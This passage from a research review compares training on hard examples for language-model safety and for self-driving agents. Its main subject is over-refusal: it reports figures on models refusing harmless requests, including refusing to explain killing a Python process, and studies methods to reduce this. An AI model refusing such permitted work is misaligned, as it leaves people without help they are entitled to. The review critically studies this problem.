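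Gupta and colleagues then trained on either the hardest half of the remaining requests or a random half. On average, half of the requests in the random half were also in the hardest half. In two further runs, they alternated each half with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which resemble the disguised requests only in style. They trained the model to respond to each look-alike with one of its own helpful answers. They trained a control model only on ordinary harmless requests.

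The table shows percentages on new requests. The harmful requests and look-alikes come from the WildJailbreak collection, and the plain harmless requests come from WildGuardMix.

| Training data | 8B: harmful answers | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: plain requests refused | 3B: harmful answers | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: plain requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
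| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

### The cost of training only on harmful requests

Training on the hardest half alone cut the larger model's harmful answers from 11.5% to 2.1%, but it raised refusal of plain harmless requests from 4.5% to 32.0%. Training on a random half raised that refusal slightly more, to 35.7%, so the choice of the hardest requests did not cause the increase. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusal rose by 61 points with the hardest half and 56 points with the random half, so choosing the hardest requests explains little of that increase. The control model's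 refusal of plain requests hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase there either.

Training only on harmful requests gives harmless ones a weight of zero, so nothing in the data penalizes a model for refusing too much. Adversarial training similarly made image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. The smaller model shows the same pattern, except that choosing the hardest requests may have added about 12 points to its refusal rate on plain requests, which reached 43.5% with the random half and 55.1% with the hardest half.

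Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data removed much of this unnecessary refusal. When the larger model was trained on the hardest half of the harmful requests, adding look-alikes lowered its refusal of look-alikes by 35 points and of plain requests by 18 points, but raised its rate of harmful answers by 3 points. Both models still refused far more often than before training.

### The cost of choosing the hardest requests

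The choice of harmful requests made a clearer difference when the data included look-alikes. The larger model gave 5.1% harmful answers and refused 49.0% of look-alikes when trained on the hardest half, compared with 7.9% and 30.0% when trained on the random half. For the smaller model, the hardest half lowered harmful answers by 3.4 points and raised refusal of look-alikes by 13.8 points. Refusal of look-alikes from WildGuardMix rose similarly, by 11 points for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. With the hardest half, the larger model refused plain requests slightly less often and the smaller model slightly more often.

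If a model received equal numbers of disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, choosing the hardest half would cause about seven extra refusals per harmful answer prevented in the larger model and about four in the smaller one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the harmful answers are. Gupta and colleagues conclude that choosing the hardest requests shifts the balance toward safety but is not simply better. They always used equal numbers of harmful requests and look-alikes, so they cannot rule out that a random half with fewer look-alikes would give the same balance.

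The researchers suggest that training on the hardest requests teaches a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak (a request disguised to get past safety training), while training on a broader selection teaches it to make finer distinctions. They did not test this explanation.

The difference in harmful answers is also small, given that the experiment had only one training run per condition. In the smaller model, training only on ordinary harmless requests unexpectedly lowered harmful answers by 8 points. In the larger model, training on the random half with look-alikes raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful WildGuardMix requests from 3.2% to 4.4%. This increase contradicts the paper's statement that harmful answers stayed well below the starting level on every safety test.

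### Harmless wording as a refusal trigger

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for over-refusal. A harmful request may also contain a polite appeal for help and mention an everyday activity, such as making a video. When training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to associate these harmless parts with refusing. Xue and colleagues call these parts refusal triggers. They play the same role as the backgrounds in the Waterbirds images.

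To test this, they had a language model remove the harmful purpose from each harmful training request while keeping as much of the rest as possible. They then rewrote each result in three more versions, each less like the original request than the last. In their main test, they trained a version of Llama 3 that had no safety restrictions, with a weight of 0.2 on harmful examples and 0.8 on harmless ones. Training raised the model's refusal rate from 4% to 71% on the harmless versions closest to the training requests, and from 2% to 45% on the most distant ones.

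Similarity to the training requests therefore mattered, but the model also refused many requests that shared little with them. When Xue and colleagues trained it only on harmful requests, it refused 100% of the closest versions and 96% of the most distant. It refused nearly everything, so specific triggers explain little of this result.

They also compared the model's internal representations of harmless requests from a separate collection with those of the triggers. Requests that the model refused were more similar to the triggers than requests it answered. This correlation supports the explanation but does not show that the similarity caused the refusals.

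### How one request's training affects another

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied how training on harmful requests changes a model's response to a look-alike. They measure the model's preference for refusing as the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. One training step on harmful requests changes this preference by approximately

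η ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, g_harmful⟩,

where η is the step size, g_harmful is the gradient of the loss on the harmful requests, and g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients that would train the model to refuse or answer the look-alike. If g_harmful overlaps more with g_refuse than with g_answer, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike, even though no training example tells it to.

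Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from different harmful requests were also similar, so their effects added up over many steps. Gradients from look-alikes varied more in direction and reinforced one another less.

The model had some of the information that the earlier model with two settings requires to tell harmful requests from look-alikes, but it did not keep the two kinds separate through to its answer. In plots of its internal representations, they were distinguishable at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in later layers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the similarity to pretraining, before any safety training.

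These studies explain why training on harmful requests affects responses to harmless ones, but none ranks requests by difficulty. The requests a model most often answers harmfully may be those that look most harmless, so learning to refuse them would affect its responses to a larger number of similar but harmless requests. That would fit Gupta and colleagues' results, but it remains untested.

### Harmless contrast examples

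The trigger explanation suggests adding harmless examples that share the harmful requests' wording. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives results for Llama 3, in percent.

| Test | Before training | With general instructions | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
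| Grade-school math problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Difficult look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples prevented much of the over-refusal but also led to more harmful answers. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with less closely matched ones, refusal of everyday requests rose to 55–60%, while harmful answers fell to about 4%. The trade-off was similar with reinforcement learning, where matched examples lowered refusal of the difficult look-alikes from 98% to 57% but raised harmful answers on SorryBench from 8% to 25%.

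The paper also states that its method brings refusal below the level before training, but its table shows refusal still above that level on every test. The comparison with general instructions may also make the method look better than it is, since a model that refuses 96% of grade-school math problems is an unusually poor baseline. All these figures come from searching for typical refusal phrases, which doesn't show whether an answer without such a phrase is useful or harmful.

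Chen and colleagues had better results with models that had already gone through safety training. Their training mixture contained 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 26% of the difficult look-alikes in OR-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture raised this to 66%, while the share of safe responses on four safety tests fell from 99.8% to 97.9%.

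The paper's method, GOAL, removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful requests. It also trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful requests separate from those of look-alikes. With GOAL, the model answered 77% of the difficult look-alikes, and 98.6% of its responses were safe. On Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the share of difficult look-alikes answered from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most 0.7 points across the three models.

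GOAL therefore reduced over-refusal with little measured downside, but the researchers tested it only on older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three of the five over-refusal tests came from the same benchmarks as the look-alike requests used in training, though results on the other two also improved.

### Training on easier examples first

Developers can also keep the easy examples and change when the model sees the hard ones. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to train three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They counted a pair as harder if the model's own answer was more similar to the unsafe answer than to the safe one. They trained in three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, they started with the easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones, keeping the easier ones available.

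On three sets of new harmful requests, this method lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 23.5% with random-order training to 9.9%. Sorting the data once from easy to hard lowered it only to 19.3%, so most of the improvement depended on the rest of the method. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

Kumar and colleagues also report almost no over-refusal, but they measured it only on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look unsafe. Models trained in random order refused at most 1.6% of these, so there was little over-refusal to prevent. The result does not show how the method would affect refusals of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

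Safety labels can be unreliable. In one of Kumar and colleagues' two source datasets, 82% of the answers labeled as preferred were unsafe, because annotators had only chosen the safer of two answers. After filtering, they kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. Without this filtering, selecting pairs on which a model disagrees with the label could emphasize misleading examples, as it did with mislabeled images.

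### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering gives a model more opportunity to work out a request's purpose. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with this reasoning balanced safety and refusal better than either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without it.

But in *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a snowball effect, in which a small mistake early in a model's reasoning grows into a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal. They therefore train models on reasoning that contains a mistake and then corrects it. Of their 1,000 examples, 800 correct a drift toward helping with a harmful request, and 200 correct needless caution about a harmless one.

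The experiments compared AdvChain with four other ways to train reasoning models for safety. STAR-1 uses examples of safe reasoning based on a written policy. SafeChain uses responses written by a powerful model and filtered by a safety classifier. UnsafeChain concentrates on hard cases by rewriting the base model's failed refusals as safe responses. RealSafe-R1 uses 15,000 examples, while the others use 1,000 each. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, in percent.

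| Training | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| STAR-1 | 17.3 | 42.0 | 33.3 |
| SafeChain | 24.0 | 28.8 | 14.7 |
| UnsafeChain | 19.3 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 4.8 | 66.4 | 60.6 |
| AdvChain | 9.0 | 18.0 | 12.7 |

UnsafeChain's focus on hard cases gave only a moderate improvement in safety here. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the share of harmful answers on one benchmark of direct requests from 43% to 50.5%. But the methods differ in more than their choice of requests, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of focusing on hard cases.

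AdvChain has by far the best balance of safety and usefulness in the table, but the trained models still refuse slightly more than before training. Zhu and colleagues report over-refusal for only two models, on two sets of harmless requests. When they varied the mixture of examples, more corrections of harmful reasoning made the models safer, while more corrections of needless caution reduced over-refusal. The trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore remained, at a better overall level, although Zhu and colleagues write that AdvChain breaks it.

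### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) argue that models often decide early whether to refuse and then use their reasoning only to justify the decision. Their method, SEAR, rewards a model for considering harmful interpretations in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it rewards only helpfulness. They hope that exploring how a request could be harmful helps the model recognize harmless requests.

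When a single reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, including on harmless requests, and the answers became less helpful. SEAR therefore computes GRPO's advantages separately for the reasoning and the answer, and caps the reward for harmful reasoning.

They combine the rate of successful defense against attacks, d, and the rate of answering look-alikes, c, into one score:

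score = √((d² + c²)/2).

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for a single reward covering both parts and 0.892 for ordinary training that rewards only the final result. This score favors uneven results, since a model that refused every request would still get 0.707. The evidence also comes from only one model with 1.5 billion parameters (made by averaging the parameters from four training runs), two types of attack and three sets of look-alikes. SEAR deliberately makes the reasoning more harmful, which could be a problem if users can read it.

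*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that penalizes unsafe content according to its severity and rewards help that stays within safety limits. The model can then give general information or suggest a safer alternative instead of choosing between full help and refusal. OpenAI reports that this improved safety and helpfulness in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with its earlier model o3. The GPT-5 comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training because the two models differ in other ways.

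## Evidence from driving logs and audits of released language models

Large driving logs contain the mix of easy and hard tasks that a real fleet of cars encounters. In the driving studies below, a task is a short scene, and it is hard if a separate model predicts a collision or if it belongs to a difficult category, such as night driving. Extra training on hard scenes usually reduced failures on them and often reduced the overall failure rate, but training only on hard scenes made some agents worse on easy ones. Audits of released language models show that the same model can have low rates of both refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones, but they cannot show how a different training mix would change any one model.

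### Scoring the difficulty of recorded scenes

Most driving is uneventful. For *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues looked at a random sample of scenes recorded by cars from the self-driving company Waymo. In about half of the scenes, the Waymo car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect it.

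The full training set covered over 14,000 hours of driving, cut into more than 5 million ten-second scenes. The researchers used it to train an agent by imitation, so the agent learned to drive like the human drivers and well-tested software in the recordings. Running the agent on every scene to find the hard ones would have been too expensive, so they trained a separate difficulty model:

1. They replayed older recordings in simulation, with various driving programs still under development controlling the car.
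2. They labeled each scene by whether the program caused a collision or near miss.
3. They trained a small network to predict this label from the road layout and the recorded movements of all road users.
4. They used the network to score the new scenes and sorted them into ten equal groups by score.

The network learned from 5,600 scenes with a collision or near miss and 80,000 without. The researchers left out most of the uneventful scenes, so the network's scores rank scenes but are not probabilities. Although the labels came from other programs, the new agent also failed more often on scenes with higher scores. Each scene includes a recording of a capable driver handling it, so few of the hard scenes are likely to be impossible.

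### Hard scenes alone or with easier ones

Bronstein and colleagues compared three ways to favor hard scenes, each using a tenth of the data. One trained only on the hardest tenth. Another weighted each group by the range of scores it covers, which gives the hardest tenth 57% of the weight and the easiest 2%. The third started with equal weights and shifted gradually toward the hard groups. After t training steps, a group with average score f had a weight, before rescaling, of

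f + (1 − f) × 0.999975^t.

The average score was 0.013 in the easiest group and 0.573 in the hardest. The hardest tenth's share of training therefore rose from 10% to 26% after 100,000 steps and to 35% after 200,000, while the easiest tenth's share fell to 4% and then 1%.

The table shows the percentage of 20,000 randomly chosen test scenes in which the agent failed. A scene counts once under "any failure", even if several things went wrong. Progress is the distance the agent covered along the route, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

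| Training scenes | Collision | Left route | Left road | Any failure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| Weighted by score range | 1.17 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| Gradual shift | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 2.92 | 80.5 |
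| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 2.94 | 80.0 |
| Hardest hundredth | 1.39 | 1.53 | 0.99 | 3.66 | 79.4 |

Training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it, so more ordinary driving added almost nothing. All three ways of favoring hard scenes reduced collisions. The abstract reports 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route adherence, which roughly matches the results of the gradual shift. The 14% is the relative fall in the share of scenes where the agent left its route, from 1.38% to 1.19%, so the agent kept to its route in about 99% of scenes either way. The differences are also modest compared with the variation between the ten training runs, which gives most of these percentages a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

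The averages don't show a trade-off between easy and hard scenes. On the hardest tenth of test scenes, training only on hard scenes and weighting by score range both caused far fewer collisions and failures than training on a random tenth. On the easiest tenth, and on scenes between the 30th and 40th percentiles of difficulty, both did about as well as the random tenth or worse, especially at staying on the route and the road. The gradual shift had more collisions on the hardest scenes than either method, but did well on the easy ones and had the lowest failure rate of the three overall.

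Adding the easiest tenth to the hardest tenth also corrected most of the weakness on easy scenes, though it doubled the amount of data. Training on only the hardest hundredth still led to slightly fewer collisions than training on all the data, but every other measure got worse.

### Oversampling with and without a correction

Another experiment by Bronstein and colleagues tested whether hard scenes help because the agent sees them more often or because they carry more weight in the training objective. A sampler drew more often from groups of scenes on which the agent's recent loss was high. Its more aggressive version soon drew at least 75% of scenes from the hardest tenth. The researchers could then scale down the loss on frequently drawn scenes so that every group again had equal weight in the objective.

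Without this correction, the collision rate was 1.06%, the lowest in the study. With the full correction it was 1.99%, worse than training on a random tenth of the data. A milder sampler showed the same pattern, with 1.32% without the correction and 1.63% with it. The benefit seems to depend on giving hard scenes more weight in the objective. The correction may also have done harm directly, because it gave large weights to the few easy scenes drawn, which makes training noisier.

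The researchers also combined this sampler with a form of DRO. Depending on the settings, the total failure rate ranged from 2.83%, the lowest in the study, to 5.14%.

### What the simulated tests leave out

Bronstein and colleagues tested their agents only in simulation. In the main tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the agent did. If the agent braked earlier than the recorded driver had, a car behind could hit it.

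The researchers tested whether this mattered by letting a second trained model control some of the other vehicles, in scenes with at least eight vehicles it could control. The agent trained with weighting by score range still had a lower failure rate than the agent trained on a random tenth (2.13% compared with 3.05%), but it covered less of the recorded driver's distance (75.5% compared with 84.6%). Some of its safety may therefore have come from driving more slowly or stopping more often, though the researchers did not determine the cause.

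### Adding a reward for safety

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used the same difficulty model on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. It compared two imitation methods, behavior cloning and MGAIL, with BC-SAC, which adds reinforcement learning. Behavior cloning copies the recorded actions directly. MGAIL, which Bronstein and colleagues also used, trains the agent in simulation until a second network cannot distinguish its driving from the recordings. BC-SAC also penalizes the agent for coming too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road.

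The table shows the percentage of scenes with a collision or a departure from the road, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives progress on all scenes.

| Method | Training scenes | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | All | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| Behavior cloning | Hardest tenth | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
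| MGAIL | All | 7.28 | 4.22 | 3.40 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| MGAIL | Hardest tenth | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| BC-SAC | All | 3.72 | 2.88 | 2.64 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| BC-SAC | Hardest tenth | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

Training on the hardest tenth of scenes reduced failures on hard scenes for every method. It also reduced the overall failure rate for behavior cloning and BC-SAC, but hardly changed it for MGAIL.

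The figures also allow a rough estimate of the failure rate on the easier half of scenes, because the overall rate should be close to the average of the two halves. By this estimate, training on the hardest tenth raised the failure rate on the easier half from 3.6% to 4.6% for behavior cloning and from 1.6% to 2.7% for MGAIL. For BC-SAC, it stayed at about 4%. The two imitation methods seem to have become somewhat worse on easy scenes, as in Bronstein and colleagues' study. The estimate is uncertain because the test sets come from different recordings and results varied by up to a percentage point between training runs.

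Progress fell for all three methods. It fell most for BC-SAC, from 95.3% to 87.6%, but progress varied so much between the runs trained on all scenes that part of this drop may be chance. The icy-road example predicts such caution when an agent cannot tell dangerous conditions from ordinary ones. BC-SAC also gets no reward for moving forward. In a separate test, adding a small reward for progress made the agent drive considerably farther with little loss of safety.

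Lu and colleagues' main claim is that BC-SAC reduces failures on the hardest scenes by 38%. This figure compares BC-SAC with MGAIL when both train on the hardest tenth, so it measures the effect of adding the reward, not of oversampling. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures the researchers examined, a replayed road user hit the agent after it left the recorded path. A real driver might have avoided some of these collisions.

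When trained on only the hardest 1% of scenes, behavior cloning failed on 6.9% of all scenes, far more than when trained on the full data. BC-SAC failed on 3.4%, the same as with the full data, but its progress fell to 75%. A reward may partly compensate for having few examples to imitate, at least for the errors it penalizes.

### Generating hard scenes

Developers can also create hard scenes instead of searching for them in recordings. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presents a programming language for describing random scenes, such as one car partly hidden behind another. A simulator turns each description into images. The researchers used the language to improve a network that finds cars in video game images.

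The original training set had 5,000 images captured while the game's cars drove around at random. The researchers replaced 250 of them, or 5%, with images of partly hidden cars. On new images of partly hidden cars, precision (the share of reported cars that were correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and recall (the share of cars found) rose from 65.7% to 67.3%. The change did not measurably hurt performance on ordinary images, where precision went from 72.9% to 73.1% and recall from 37.1% to 37.0%. All figures are averages over eight training runs.

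In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues started from an image in which the network mistook a single car for three. They varied one feature at a time and found that the car's model, color, angle and closeness to the camera mattered more than the background. They then replaced 10% of the training images and again tested the network on ordinary images. Adding similarly hard images of many different cars close to the camera helped, raising precision from 82.9% to 87.4%, though recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Adding cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image did harm, lowering precision to 78.7%.

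Simulated scenes can also improve a model's performance on real recordings. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path from camera images. They added simulated scenes to 28,130 real samples from nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which only 12% of the training samples show night driving and 11% show turns. One simulated set matched the real data's proportions. The other emphasized hard cases, with 41% night driving and 54% turns, and included rare events such as pedestrians stepping into the road.

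The table below shows results on real test scenes. Distance is the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's path. Hard scenes are those with night driving, turns or rain.

| Training data | Easy: distance (m) | Easy: collisions (%) | Hard: distance (m) | Hard: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Real and ordinary simulated | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.74 |
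| Real and hard simulated | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The hard simulated scenes nearly halved both errors on hard real scenes and slightly improved results on easy ones. Ordinary simulated scenes helped a little more on easy scenes.

These benefits depended on the model. VAD, an older driving system, hardly improved on hard scenes when Xiao and colleagues added the same simulated data. Its average distance only fell from 0.88 to 0.87 meters. The tests were also easier than driving, because the model planned the next three seconds from a recording and its plan didn't affect what happened next.

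### Refusals and harmful answers in 21 language models

Language models also trade usefulness against caution, and audits can compare this tradeoff across released models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measured how often 21 models with downloadable weights refuse harmless requests and how often they give harmful answers to harmful requests. The main comparison uses OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 harmless requests that look risky and 655 harmful ones. Another language model judged the responses. The table gives percentages for five models.

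| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Across the models, the rates of strict and permissive errors had a correlation of −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 means no linear relation. Qwen-2.5-7B made few errors of either kind and Airavata made many of both, so a model with fewer errors of one kind need not make more of the other. The paper's text gives a range of 0.26% to 40.70% for refusals of harmless requests, but the detailed results list a lower rate of 0.04% for Mistral-7B.

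However, the near-zero correlation depends on one unusual model, Airavata. Without it, the same OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.40, which suggests a moderate trade-off but could still be chance with only 20 models (p ≈ 0.08). Noisy measurement may also hide a relationship. A second judge's results correlated with the first's at 0.99 for refusals but only 0.36 for harmful answers.

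OR-Bench reportedly found a much stronger trade-off. According to My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Says No to Everything*, models that rejected more harmful requests also rejected more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The two results use different models and measures. The audit counts harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing, for instance by correcting a harmful assumption in the question.

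Some of the refusals in the audit fit the earlier explanation that models learn to associate harmless words with refusing. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless requests in a set about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

### Why an audit cannot show the effect of training

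The audited models differ in size, pretraining data and safety training, so a comparison between them mixes the effects of all three. Suppose a weak model refuses 20% of harmless requests and answers 10% of harmful ones, and milder safety training would have changed these rates to 10% and 20%. A stronger model refuses 1% of harmless requests and answers 2% of harmful ones, and stricter training would have changed these rates to 2% and 1%. In each model, reducing one kind of error increases the other, but the weak model makes more errors of both kinds, so comparing the two models suggests that the errors rise together.

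The audit therefore does not conflict with the earlier fine-tuning experiment, where choosing the hardest harmful requests made the same model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked similar. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that changes only the training mixture.

Refusals of harmless requests on OR-Bench fell from 11.1% in Llama-3-8B to 3.7% in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful answers rose only from 0.3% to 0.5%. This shows that a developer can greatly reduce over-refusal with little increase in harmful answers, but again not which change in training was responsible.

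### What developers report about newer models

The audit covers only models with downloadable weights, so the main evidence on the leading closed models comes from their developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests related to its usage policy, bias and users' wellbeing. It reports that the later Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

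Results like these depend on which subjects the tests include. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refusing nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The article attributes these results to Anthropic's protective policies, so they may reflect a deliberate restriction rather than a side effect of training on hard examples.
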